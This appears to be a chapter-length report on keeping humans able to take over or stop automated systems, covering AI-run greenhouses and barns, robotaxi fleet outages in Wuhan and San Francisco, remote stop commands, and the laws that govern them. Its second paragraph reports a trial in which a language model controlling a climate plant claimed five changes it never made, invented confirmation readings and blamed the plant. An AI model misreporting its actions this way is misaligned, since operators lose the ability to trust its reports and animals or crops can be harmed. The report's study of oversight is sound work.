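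The tomato plant tended by Claude survived 100 days and bore fruit. Vedhathiri's *AI Kept a Tomato Plant Alive Without Human Support* reports that a hardware failure shut the system down during the run. Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), the programme for a talk by DeVido, mentions a crash on day 30 and a separate "guardian" program for recovery. In @d33v33d0's *CLAUDE + SOL*, the developer explains that the model chose how long to pause after each check. A farm should set a maximum for that interval outside the model, because a model that is paused through a hot afternoon can't restart itself to correct a pause that was too long.

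A trial on an industrial climate plant, reported in *Narrow and Deep* (2026), is more worrying. A safety layer checked every command from a language model and refused 25 of 61, including 15 that named a setting the model was not allowed to change in that run. In one run, the model issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported making five changes, four of them with invented confirmation readings. When it detected that the setting had not moved, it attributed this to the plant.

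*Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) describes a language model that chose fan and heater settings for a greenhouse, and presents the model's written reasons as a source of transparency. Those reasons may help a researcher improve the system, but a worker taking over a barn at night should read the fan speeds and valve positions from the equipment itself.

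Simulations can't yet replace trials with real plants. *SlowLab* (2026), which tests AI agents on a simulated greenhouse, first compared its simulator with records from a real greenhouse. The typical error in air temperature was about 2.6 °C, which is more than the 2 °C that Vakhnovskyi allows the AI, so a controller that stays within this limit in the simulator could still exceed it in a real greenhouse.

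A greenhouse controller that learns its climate limits in training should still have a separate thermostat to cap the temperature. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) trains a controller to maximise profit while limiting its total climate violations over time. Depending on how the total is calculated, one hour at 10 °C too hot can count the same as ten hours at 1 °C too hot, even though plants may recover only from the milder heat.

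### What European law requires

The EU's *Council Directive 98/58/EC* (1998) requires anyone who keeps farm animals to inspect all automated equipment essential to the animals' health and well-being at least once a day. They must fix any defect immediately or take other steps to protect the animals. Where animals depend on artificial ventilation, the farm must also have a backup that supplies enough fresh air and a regularly tested alarm that warns of a breakdown.

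The daily inspection would catch a worn belt or a dirty sensor, but a fan failure can kill animals within an hour, so protection then depends almost entirely on the alarm and the backup. The directive's annex doesn't set a time within which the backup must start, require it to be independent of the main controller, or define "regularly". A farm could comply even if the backup and the main controller were on the same circuit breaker.

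The daily inspection requirement applies to milking robots because its wording covers any automated equipment the animals' health depends on. The alarm and backup rules cover only ventilation, and the annex sets no maximum time between milkings. The directive does not cover greenhouses without animals.

The directive was still in force in early December 2026. UNEP's *Council Directive 98/58/EC concerning the protection of animals kept for farming purposes* lists a 2017 regulation as the directive's latest amendment. According to a presentation on EU policy published by the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, 2026), a proposal for new welfare rules was expected in December, for the first sectors only. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* gives the date as 9 December and describes leaked plans on cages and the killing of male chicks, but its account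 does not cover alarms or automated equipment.

England, now outside the EU, has a similar duty. Its *General conditions under which farmed animals must be kept* require essential automated equipment to be checked for defects at least once a day.

### Who can still run it by hand

Manual control is useful only if someone on the farm knows which settings to use. Greenhouse computers have operated the vents and valves for decades, but growers have kept making the harder decisions. According to WUR's *4th edition of autonomous greenhouse challenge is now really underway*, they still use their knowledge and experience to choose the temperature, plant spacing and harvest date. The algorithms in the Dutch trial took over these decisions.

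Nobody seems to have measured how much of this skill growers lose after years of automation. Indirect evidence suggests that farms may run short of skilled people before those people lose their skill. The Dutch trial's report lists a shortage of skilled labour as one reason for automating greenhouses, and notes that there are fewer farms and more growing area per grower. The pig farmer in Better Farming was one of only two people working full-time in the barn.

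Inexperienced workers can choose the wrong manual settings. According to a fact sheet on pig housing from Bay County, Michigan, workers who don't know how a good ventilation system behaves often report that the barn is too cold or the fans are moving too much air when the system is working as designed. Given manual control, such a worker might turn the fans down to help the pigs, which would slowly harm them.

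The automated system's records can supply better settings. Ling points out that many greenhouse managers store their data without analysing it fully. A year of records from a healthy barn or greenhouse shows which fan speeds and watering intervals worked at each outdoor temperature. The farmer can copy these onto a card beside the control panel, leaving out any period when the controller was not working properly. New workers should run the barn from the card for an hour with an experienced person present. They should do this in both winter and summer, to learn how cold the air feels when the fans are set correctly.

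## Stopping a whole fleet at once

When a barn's controller fails, a farmer can run the barn by hand using instructions on a wall card. If a bad software update disables every controller of that make, hundreds of farms will each need someone who can do this on the same night. Similarly, when a company stops hundreds of driverless taxis, they may all need help at once, and there won't be enough people to help them all.

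### When one machine's fault concerns the whole fleet

A software error in one taxi may be a reason to stop the others, unlike a worn brake, because every car with the same version will probably do the same thing in the same situation. An error in a shared map affects only the cars that reach the place where the map is wrong. A network failure can stop cars all over a city even if the cars themselves have no faults.

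When and where incidents happen often points to their cause. Map errors produce incidents in one place over several days, while network failures produce them everywhere within minutes. Software errors tend to begin soon after an update and affect only the cars that have received it.

Three Waymos drove into the same closed freeway construction zone in November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. If each car had an independent one in 1,000 chance of missing a closure (an invented figure), all three would miss it one time in a billion. A common cause is much more likely, either in the software or in how the crew marked the closure. Either way, the next Waymo would probably have driven in too, so an operator can restrict the fleet before knowing the exact cause.

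### From one manoeuvre to every car

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bar one manoeuvre, such as pulling over after a collision | The fault lies in one known behaviour | Does nothing if the diagnosis is wrong |
| Bar a road type, an area or a kind of weather | The fault appears only in certain conditions | Someone has to know when those conditions apply |
| Finish current trips, then go home | The fault adds a small risk to each mile | Cars keep driving with the fault |
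| Park at the nearest suitable place | The fault is serious, but the cars can still drive a short way safely | Kerb space runs out, and passengers are left far from home |
| Stop at once | Every further metre is dangerous | Cars block traffic and emergency routes |

Narrow restrictions keep most of the service running, but they can be hard to apply. A car can't avoid construction zones it fails to recognise, so the operator has to bar a whole class of road, as California did with freeways. Weather restrictions can also be hard to narrow. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets. Pausing only while it rains would be a narrower restriction, but a street can stay flooded for hours afterwards.

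The choice between finishing trips and stopping at once depends on how dangerous the fault is. Suppose 400 taxis have an average of 3 miles left to drive, and a sudden stop in a traffic lane causes an injury crash once in 10,000 times (both figures are invented). Stopping them all at once would cause 400 ÷ 10,000 = 0.04 injury crashes on average. Finishing the trips takes 1,200 miles, so it is safer unless the fault causes more than

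0.04 ÷ 1,200 = one injury crash per 30,000 miles.

That is about nine times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. A fleet whose crash rate has tripled is well below that level and should finish its trips, but one that has stopped detecting pedestrians could easily be above it. The calculation also leaves out ambulances stuck behind the stopped cars, which is another reason to let the cars finish.

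### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Many cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped at once in Wuhan on a Tuesday evening. Police began receiving calls at about 8:57 pm, according to Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. Cars stood on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic police officer said at least 100 were affected, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The city's fleet had over 1,000 cars in late 2024, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), so the failure may have affected only a minority of them.

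The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic. Wang Zhen (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Nobody answered Lu's calls to customer service, and after about half an hour a recorded message in the car cited a "network issue". Police reported no injuries in the city, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the robotaxis from behind.

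Lu's car eventually drove itself to the shoulder, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* (2026), a Hong Kong report, so at least one of the stopped cars could still drive. It could probably have left the fast lane much earlier if its software had been designed to do so without help.

The police's preliminary finding was "system failure", which could mean almost anything. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang Zhen that a break in communication between the cars and the company's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. An industry source quoted by HK01 thought that a safety self-check had stopped the cars. Both could be right, since a lost connection might trigger such a check. If so, each car stopped as its designers intended, but the hundred stopped cars still obstructed busy roads.

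Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. Officials from three national agencies then met the cities that host robotaxis, and China stopped issuing new permits, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add cars, start new test projects or expand to new cities, but Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide kept their existing services running. This was a sensible compromise while regulators didn't know whether other fleets had the same weakness, though it also held back companies whose cars had not stopped.

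The freeze lasted about three months. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that China gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June. Passengers in three Wuhan districts could book Apollo Go cars again by 3 August, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A month later, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that users on the city's outskirts completed trips in one district, but in another the app took orders and no cars came.

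Baidu had still not published the cause or its fixes, according to FintecDaily, so outsiders can't judge whether the cars that returned would stop again if the same thing happened.

China's new mandatory standard for automated driving addresses the suspected weakness. According to Wang Tiemei's *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (2026), the June draft allows a driving system to use remote assistance but not to depend on it to drive. If the connection fails, the car must reach a safe stop using its own systems. The final version, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, regulates when and how a car makes a minimal risk manoeuvre (Global Times, *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*).

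Shanghai's October 2026 rules for test and demonstration vehicles, summarised in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), require the company to send someone to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes. They also require one remote safety officer per car or, with official approval, one for every three cars. A company can easily meet the 15-minute limit for a single breakdown. If 100 cars stopped together, it would need 100 people ready to leave, or crews that could each deal with several cars.

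### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

In San Francisco, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But requests for confirmation came faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at the junctions.

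Waymo (2026) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, a timeline:

- about noon: cars detect the first dark signals
- about 3 pm: Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power
- about 5 pm: requests for confirmation rise far above normal
- about 5:55 pm: Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the recall
- next day: service resumes, except where the power is still out

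Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help, an average of nearly two per car. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had causes other than the blackout, such as ordinary congestion. A hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops.

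People had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually. SFCTA also reports that at least three Waymos obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Three cars are a tiny share of 1,593 stops, so the total is a poor measure of the harm, which depended far more on where the cars stopped.

Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge in requests. If it had started to thin out the fleet when several junctions went dark, fewer cars would have been waiting at 5 pm. The company now has an alert for sudden rises in requests, but some cars will already be waiting when it goes off. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often, which is probably more useful. But some of those requests may be worth making, since police officers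 were directing traffic by hand at some junctions that night.

At a conference in January, the commission's officials asked about the stoppages, and Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later it voluntarily released the figures but argued that the event raised no safety issue for the commission to address in its current rulemaking. At the city's hearing in March, Waymo apologised but would not say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. City officials complained that the company had been slow to respond to them, taking almost an hour in one case.

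### Getting the cars out of the way

A fleet that stops in traffic during an emergency can create a second one. The San Francisco blackout also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an earthquake could do the same on a larger scale. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Koopman said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

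The best protection is a car that can park itself without the network. Suppose 100 cars stop in traffic and five recovery crews each take 30 minutes to clear a car. Clearing them all takes ten hours, and the cars block lanes for a combined 525 hours. If 95 of them park themselves out of the way, the crews clear the other five in half an hour, and the total falls to 2.5 hours. The total falls by much more than the number of stranded cars because none of the five has to wait for a crew to finish with another car.

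Stopping when a "keep going" signal is lost suits a single tractor. But if a whole fleet of cars relied on such a signal from a central server, every server failure would stop all of them at once. A taxi that can drive safely by itself should instead carry on for a few minutes after it loses contact with the server, then park.

The cars also shouldn't all park at the same time or in the same place. In San Francisco, Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to its depots in waves. That requires a working connection, so each car should store a list of parking places and how long to wait before parking, in case the network is down. Empty cars can park first, while cars on a freeway exit it before looking for a space. The lists should exclude roads outside fire stations and hospitals.

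Some cars will still get stuck, and the company needs staff who are free to deal with the most dangerous cases. Waymo said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for police and firefighters. A company can prevent this by reserving operators for its emergency hotline, but they have to be extra staff. In the earlier example of ten operators and 200 calls an hour, moving two of them off ordinary calls would raise the average wait from 6 seconds to about 48.

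Recovery crews should clear emergency routes first, even if other cars have waited longer. City dispatchers know which routes matter at that moment, so they need a way to tell the company directly. Police and firefighters must also be able to move a car themselves, as they did at least twice during the blackout. San Francisco officials objected that this was not their job, and Waymo agreed that the city had relied on them too much.

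### Protecting the stop command

A channel that can halt every tractor or bus in a fleet can do a great deal of damage if an attacker gains control of it, or if an employee accidentally selects the whole fleet instead of one vehicle.

Farm machinery has already been disabled remotely. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of it travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where a remote lock kept the combine harvesters from starting. The same kind of lock could also stop a farmer's own harvester because of a mistake, a dispute or a break-in at the company that controls it.

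Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested a Chinese-made Yutong bus in 2025 and found that the manufacturer had remote access to its battery and power control systems for updates and diagnostics. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. It found no evidence that Yutong had done so, and the company said it followed local laws. Ruter still announced stricter security requirements for future purchases, which is reasonable because a city has to plan for what a supplier could do, even if the supplier doesn't intend to do it.

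The most valuable precaution is to limit what the command can do. Commanding each vehicle to carry out its own safe stop is far less dangerous than cutting its power. For a bus with a driver, the remote command could be limited to preventing the bus from restarting once it is parked. The system can also limit how many vehicles one command reaches per minute, which reduces the damage from misuse and staggers legitimate stops.

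With authentication, a vehicle obeys a command only if it comes with proof of who sent it. The vehicle should also check that the command is recent and record it where the sender cannot alter the record. Authentication can fail, for example when a certificate expires, so the stop button and the vehicle's own monitor have to work without it.

Requiring two people to approve a fleet stop protects against mistakes and a single dishonest employee, but it takes time. If the second person needs two minutes to respond, 400 taxis averaging 15 mph will drive a total of 200 miles. If the fault causes an injury crash every 30,000 miles, the delay leads to an average of 0.007 crashes. That rises to 0.2, which is hard to accept, if the fault causes a crash every 1,000 miles. A good compromise would let one person stop a single vehicle or a small group at any time, and would pre-approve a fleet stop for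 a few extreme triggers.

A local override lets someone at the machine drive it by hand after a remote stop. This helps a farmer whose machine was stopped by mistake, but it also helps a thief. The owner could keep a physical key that restores manual driving while leaving the automated system off. The override should not cancel a stop caused by a mechanical fault, since a tractor with failing brakes is dangerous whoever drives it.

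### A bad update at harvest

Suppose a manufacturer sends a faulty update to 300 driverless tractors that haul grain away from combine harvesters, and by noon most of them have stopped. Very few block a road. But without a tractor alongside, each combine has to stop harvesting and drive to the edge of the field to unload. If each combine normally harvests 100 acres a day and loses a quarter of that, a three-day repair leaves up to 300 × 25 × 3 = 22,500 acres uncut, perhaps with rain on the way.

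Sending the update to 15 tractors first would prevent most of this. If the fault stops a tractor once in every 50 working hours, 15 tractors working ten hours each will have about three stoppages on the first day, with only a 5% chance of none. But a fault that appears once in 1,000 hours has an 86% chance of going unnoticed that day. Manufacturers should therefore send only urgent safety updates during harvest, and keep the previous version on the tractor so that a farmer can go back to it without a mobile signal.

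Farmers whose tractors have cabs can drive them by hand, but they will all be looking for drivers in the same week. A neighbour who has promised to help may also need drivers, so an agreement with someone whose machines come from another manufacturer is better.

A manufacturer's update won't help if the fault lies in something all manufacturers use, such as satellite positioning. In May 2024 a solar storm disrupted satellite positioning during the planting season in the American Midwest. 404 Media reported that some farmers had to stop planting because their guidance systems had become unreliable.

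If a manufacturer finds a dangerous fault in its barn controllers, it should switch the barns to their separate thermostats in stages, starting with farms where someone is awake to check that the fans are turning.

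## Who may order a stop and who answers for the handover

A manufacturer can stop its own machines whenever it chooses, but someone else needs the legal power to stop them if it refuses. California has broad power to stop robotaxis and can use it quickly. For farm machines such powers are patchy, and few laws specify how soon a person must be able to take control.

### What California can do to a fleet

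California's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that let it restrict a fleet without shutting it down. Its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers commercial services, allows the department to reduce the number of cars in an area, bar driving on certain types of road or in certain weather, shorten the hours of service or require a person aboard, among other restrictions. The department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also mentions limits on speed.

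If such limits would not be enough, the department can suspend or revoke the permit. The grounds determine how soon the order takes effect.

| | Ordinary order | Immediate order |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of grounds | Misleading data; an unreasonable risk of injury | An imminent hazard; an open federal recall of the driving system |
| Notice | 30 days | None |
| Deadline to request a hearing | 10 days | 5 days |
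| Hearing | Before the order takes effect | Within 21 days of the request |
| Cars in the meantime | Keep running | Stay off the road, or within the new limits |

A company that requests a hearing on the fifth day could spend 26 days off the road before it gets one. It then has to show why the suspension should end, and the department's director, or an employee the director appoints, decides. This process is reasonable while people are in danger, but it gives the company little protection against a mistaken order. The law firm Covington also notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", so a company can't work out in advance how many crashes would make it lose its permit.

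The clause on immediate restrictions mistakenly refers to a hazard from "testing", although it belongs to the rules for commercial service. A company might argue that the clause doesn't cover paid rides, but this would probably fail because another clause allows immediate restrictions when "deployment" poses an imminent hazard. The department restricted Waymo without notice in November 2026.

The recall ground is easier to prove, since the department only has to point to the recall. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026, according to CBS News, because their software had failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures. A company that reports a defect gives the department a reason to park the affected cars. This could discourage companies from reporting defects, although federal law requires them to and the department doesn't have to act on the report.

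The same powers cover self-driving cars that people own. If the department suspends a manufacturer's permit, the manufacturer must tell the owners, and the affected cars may not drive themselves on public streets until the department lifts the suspension. The manufacturer must also keep a privately owned car from driving itself until the car has the latest safety updates. That requires either a remote switch or a check in the car's software. The check is safer, because an attacker can't use it to stop every car at once.

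Police officers have a more limited power: since 1 July 2026, they have been able to issue notices of noncompliance for traffic violations. The company must send each notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review. The notice carries no fine under the rule and is mainly useful as evidence. Ten notices about the same manoeuvre would give the department a good reason to restrict that manoeuvre.

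### Thirty seconds and two minutes

Since July 2026, companies that operate driverless vehicles have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, on a dedicated phone line and through a voice device on the vehicle. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the vehicle, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. The statute, as published by FindLaw, exempts trucks of 10,001 pounds or more from the voice device requirement but not from the phone line requirement.

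Officials can also send a company an "emergency geofencing message" instructing it to keep its cars out of an area. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. The statute sets no deadline for cars to leave the area, although FreightWaves describes the rule as a duty to leave within two minutes. A car half a mile inside the boundary needs two more minutes to get out at 15 mph, and one stuck behind a fire engine may not be able to leave. The California DMV first drafted a broader definition of the area to avoid, then narrowed it after stakeholders objected that it went beyond the statute.

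Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders may send these messages by any commonly available means. This saves time in a fire but makes the messages easier to forge. The statute doesn't require companies to verify the sender. They should agree with each agency on a way to do so when it signs up, since they have 30 business days to set up the arrangement.

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a further law that deals with failures of a whole fleet. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. Companies will then have to acknowledge each geofencing message within two minutes and have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they might need at once. If a fleet fails, the company must immediately tell local governments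 where its cars are and what condition they are in. It must also send technicians to cars it can't recover remotely.

Cities will be able to seek up to $10,000 for each car that blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. The 30-minute limit is too generous. A car that holds up an ambulance for 25 minutes could cause a patient's death, and the company would owe nothing under this provision.

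### Texas, Washington and London

A lawyer interviewed by FreightWaves counted at least 26 states with lighter rules than California. In Texas, where many driverless trucks run, a 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial service. A company certifies its own vehicles as able to obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition, and it doesn't have to complete a minimum number of test miles. But Texas can suspend or restrict the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas differs from California mainly in how much it checks beforehand, and less in its power to stop a fleet afterwards.

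At the federal level, NHTSA relies on recalls. A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect has five working days to report it and must repair it for free. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order the recall. A recall requires a repair but generally doesn't forbid anyone to drive the vehicle in the meantime. NHTSA would normally have to go to court to halt a fleet at once against the company's wishes. This limit matters less when the repair is a software update that can reach every car within days, provided the company already knows how to fix the fault.

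Federal law may also limit what states can demand. Covington suggests that some of California's design requirements, such as the voice device and a cabin light that shows when the system is driving, could conflict with NHTSA's authority over vehicle design. Limits on where and when a fleet may drive are probably less open to this challenge, because states have long controlled the use of their roads. The Teamsters union, by contrast, objects that the rules are too permissive. CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* reports that it is suing because the state now allows companies to seek permits for driverless heavy trucks.

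Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how an approved vehicle drives itself. Ministers can suspend, change or withdraw the authorisation, order the company to correct a problem, or fine it. If no one aboard is in charge of the vehicle, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The British system is simpler than California's, in which the DMV licenses the vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission separately licenses the passenger service. But it is mostly not yet in operation, and the government has been aiming to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

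### When the UN rules take effect

UN Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. It will take effect on the day of its adoption, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the United Nations' 1958 agreement on vehicle rules object. A country can agree to the regulation but delay applying it.

Governments adopted Global Technical Regulation 26 in June 2026 under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. Neither country has joined the 1958 agreement. A country that votes for a global regulation must consider it under its own lawmaking procedures but doesn't have to adopt it, so Regulation 26 has no set date for applying to cars in San Francisco or Wuhan.

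National authorities approve vehicles under Regulation 185 and can act against those that don't comply. Neither regulation creates an international body that can stop a car, so how quickly authorities can stop one will still depend on national law.

In May 2026, experts were still discussing whom the rules should protect. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts questioned whether a driving system would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to return to the proposal in July. The draft already listed animals' behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, so a car under these rules is supposed to cope with a cow in the road even though the definition of road users doesn't include animals.

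### California's rule for tractors

On a California farm, the person who stops a tractor is supposed to be on board. Section 3441(b) of the state's workplace-safety rules requires self-propelled equipment to have "an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" while it moves under its own power. According to Agri-Pulse, the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop workers jumping off moving machines. The Mendocino Voice describes an exception for machines that go no faster than 2 mph, whose operators may leave the normal driving position if they stay within 10 feet of the controls and can see the path ahead.

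In 2018, equipment manufacturers petitioned California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to allow the operator to be off the machine, provided that the farm followed the manufacturer's instructions. The board refused in 2019 (*Amended Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board*, 2019). Even with good safety data, the rule would have been weak, because each manufacturer could have set its own legal standard by rewriting the manual.

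Monarch's petition was more specific. California's *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* lists emergency stop buttons on both sides and the rear of the tractor, signs readable from 50 feet, and a system to keep the tractor inside its working area. The board refused this petition too, in 2022. It considered new rules premature until Monarch's trial had produced results, and it rejected the company's argument that the old rule was ambiguous about driverless tractors.

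Cal/OSHA's 2024 memo allows driverless machines away from workers. Angela Godwin, Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner, goes further, arguing that Cal/OSHA has no jurisdiction over a field without employees because it isn't a "place of employment". The agency had not confirmed this reading by the end of August 2026. On either reading, a tractor operating legally in an empty field can become illegal when a worker comes in to check the irrigation. The published accounts of the memo mention no time limit for stopping it.

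The board's staff have set out four options:

- allow only light, slow driverless machines near workers
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing
- have Cal/OSHA approve each machine before commercial use
- make no new rule, and keep granting exemptions case by case

By the end of August 2026 the board had not begun formal rulemaking, though it later scheduled a stakeholder meeting for 1 December. Michael Miiller of the winegrape growers' association told The Mendocino Voice that unions want data from California farms, but the law prevents anyone from collecting it. An exemption for a well-designed trial looks like the best way to resolve this. Agtonomy, which makes automation kits for tractors, has already applied for one.

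A Cal/OSHA inspector who finds an imminent hazard to workers can also prohibit the use of the equipment on the spot, whereas federal inspectors in other states generally have to ask a court. But the inspector has to know about the machine first, and Godwin's office keeps no inventory of driverless farm machines. It learns about new ones from growers, field days and public announcements.

### European rules on supervision and stop buttons

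The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, has the most direct rule on supervising driverless farm machines. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information from the machine, stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The function must also alert that person to dangerous situations, and the machine must not be able to run unless the function is active.

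This would prevent a farmer from sending out a weeding robot with nobody responsible for it. It could also cause many stops where mobile coverage is poor, if losing the connection counts as losing the supervisory function. Tractors mostly come under a separate EU law on the approval of agricultural vehicles, so the regulation covers a small field robot more clearly than a large driverless tractor.

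The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt in a "safe state", which would allow a barn's fans to keep running after the AI had lost control of them. The Act leaves cars and tractors largely to their own approval laws, but it can apply to a field robot if the robot's AI performs a safety function that requires outside assessment.

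The EU AI Act's original starting date for AI in products such as weeding robots is 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to a year. Under either date, a manufacturer of weeding robots had no duty under the Act in December 2026 to fit a stop button.

### The duty that Montana dropped

Montana came close to a more general duty in 2025. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) covered critical infrastructure that AI controlled in whole or in part. Whoever used the AI had to be able to disable its control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Before a full shutdown, they had to consider the disruption it might cause. They also had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI and review it each year.

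Those duties would be a good basis for rules for a barn. A "reasonable time" would be well under the 30 minutes that pigs may survive without ventilation on a hot day. The phrase is vague, but a court could at least compare it with the animals' survival time. An annual test would show whether anyone still knew how to run the fans.

The legislature then removed the shutdown duty. The enacted version, Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires only that the user write a reasonable risk management policy after putting the system into service. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST. The wording, now in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), does not require a test, an annual review or the ability to switch the AI off. A plan the user has already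 prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

The Act probably does not cover an ordinary farm. It takes its definition of a critical infrastructure facility from a part of the state code that deals with minerals, oil and gas. A dam or water-supply system that also serves farms would be more likely to qualify.

Even at a facility that qualifies, the duty applies only if the AI makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. The Act doesn't define "consequential decision", and it excludes AI intended for a "narrow procedural task". The owner of a ventilation controller could argue that setting fan speeds is such a task, although a wrong setting could kill the whole herd.

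### One handover, minute by minute

When a handover ends in an injury, several people may share the blame. Suppose a car-sharing company rents out a level 3 car, which can drive itself on motorways. The car's manufacturer employs remote staff to help when it gets stuck.

| Time | What happens | Who is likely to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Because of a dirty sensor, the car detects roadworks late and requests a takeover | The manufacturer, if the software should have noticed the dirt; the car-sharing company, if it skipped the cleaning |
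| 0:10 | The driver is asleep, and the car stops in its lane | The driver, for sleeping; the manufacturer, if the car could have reached the shoulder |
| 1:30 | A remote operator suggests a path to the shoulder | The manufacturer, as the operator's employer |
| 1:45 | The car moves and hits a motorcyclist | The manufacturer, for the operator's advice or for software that failed to check the path |
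| 6:00 | The driver wakes, switches the system off and drives away from the scene | The driver |

Until the driver takes the wheel, the manufacturer's software does all the driving, so the driver can be at fault only for failing to respond, and how serious that failure is depends on the driver's role. California's rules require the user of a level 3 car to be receptive to takeover requests and evident failures. The California DMV's testing rules require a test driver to watch the road and be able to take over immediately. Missing a hazard that the software also missed is therefore a much worse failure for a test driver than for someone who has rented the car.

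An employer normally has to pay for harm its staff cause through carelessness at work. The remote operator is therefore unlikely to have to pay the motorcyclist's medical bills, but could still lose their job or face prosecution. If the operator works for a contractor in another country, the motorcyclist may have to find out which company to sue.

The car's records may not show who was at fault. California requires the recorder to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. In this example, the collision happens 105 seconds after the takeover request, so a recorder that kept only the minimum would have no data on the request, the sleeping driver or the stop. German law requires these cars to store the time and place of each takeover request, change of control and technical fault, which is a much better record of a handover. A manufacturer that wants to defend itself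 should keep both the sensor data and this log.

### Who pays in Britain and Germany

The British Act protects the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light while its approved system is on, that person commits no driving offence. They are still responsible for other duties, such as insuring the car. The protection ends when the time allowed for a takeover runs out, even if they haven't touched the controls.

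In the example, the sleeping driver would lose the immunity at about the moment the car stopped in its lane. That is fair if the alarm was loud and ten seconds was enough, but some people need longer to wake and take in the road situation. British regulators will in effect decide how much blame falls on slow drivers when they approve the takeover time for each car.

Compensation for the motorcyclist is a separate matter from immunity from prosecution. Under an earlier British law, from 2018, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The victim therefore doesn't have to prove a software fault before being paid.

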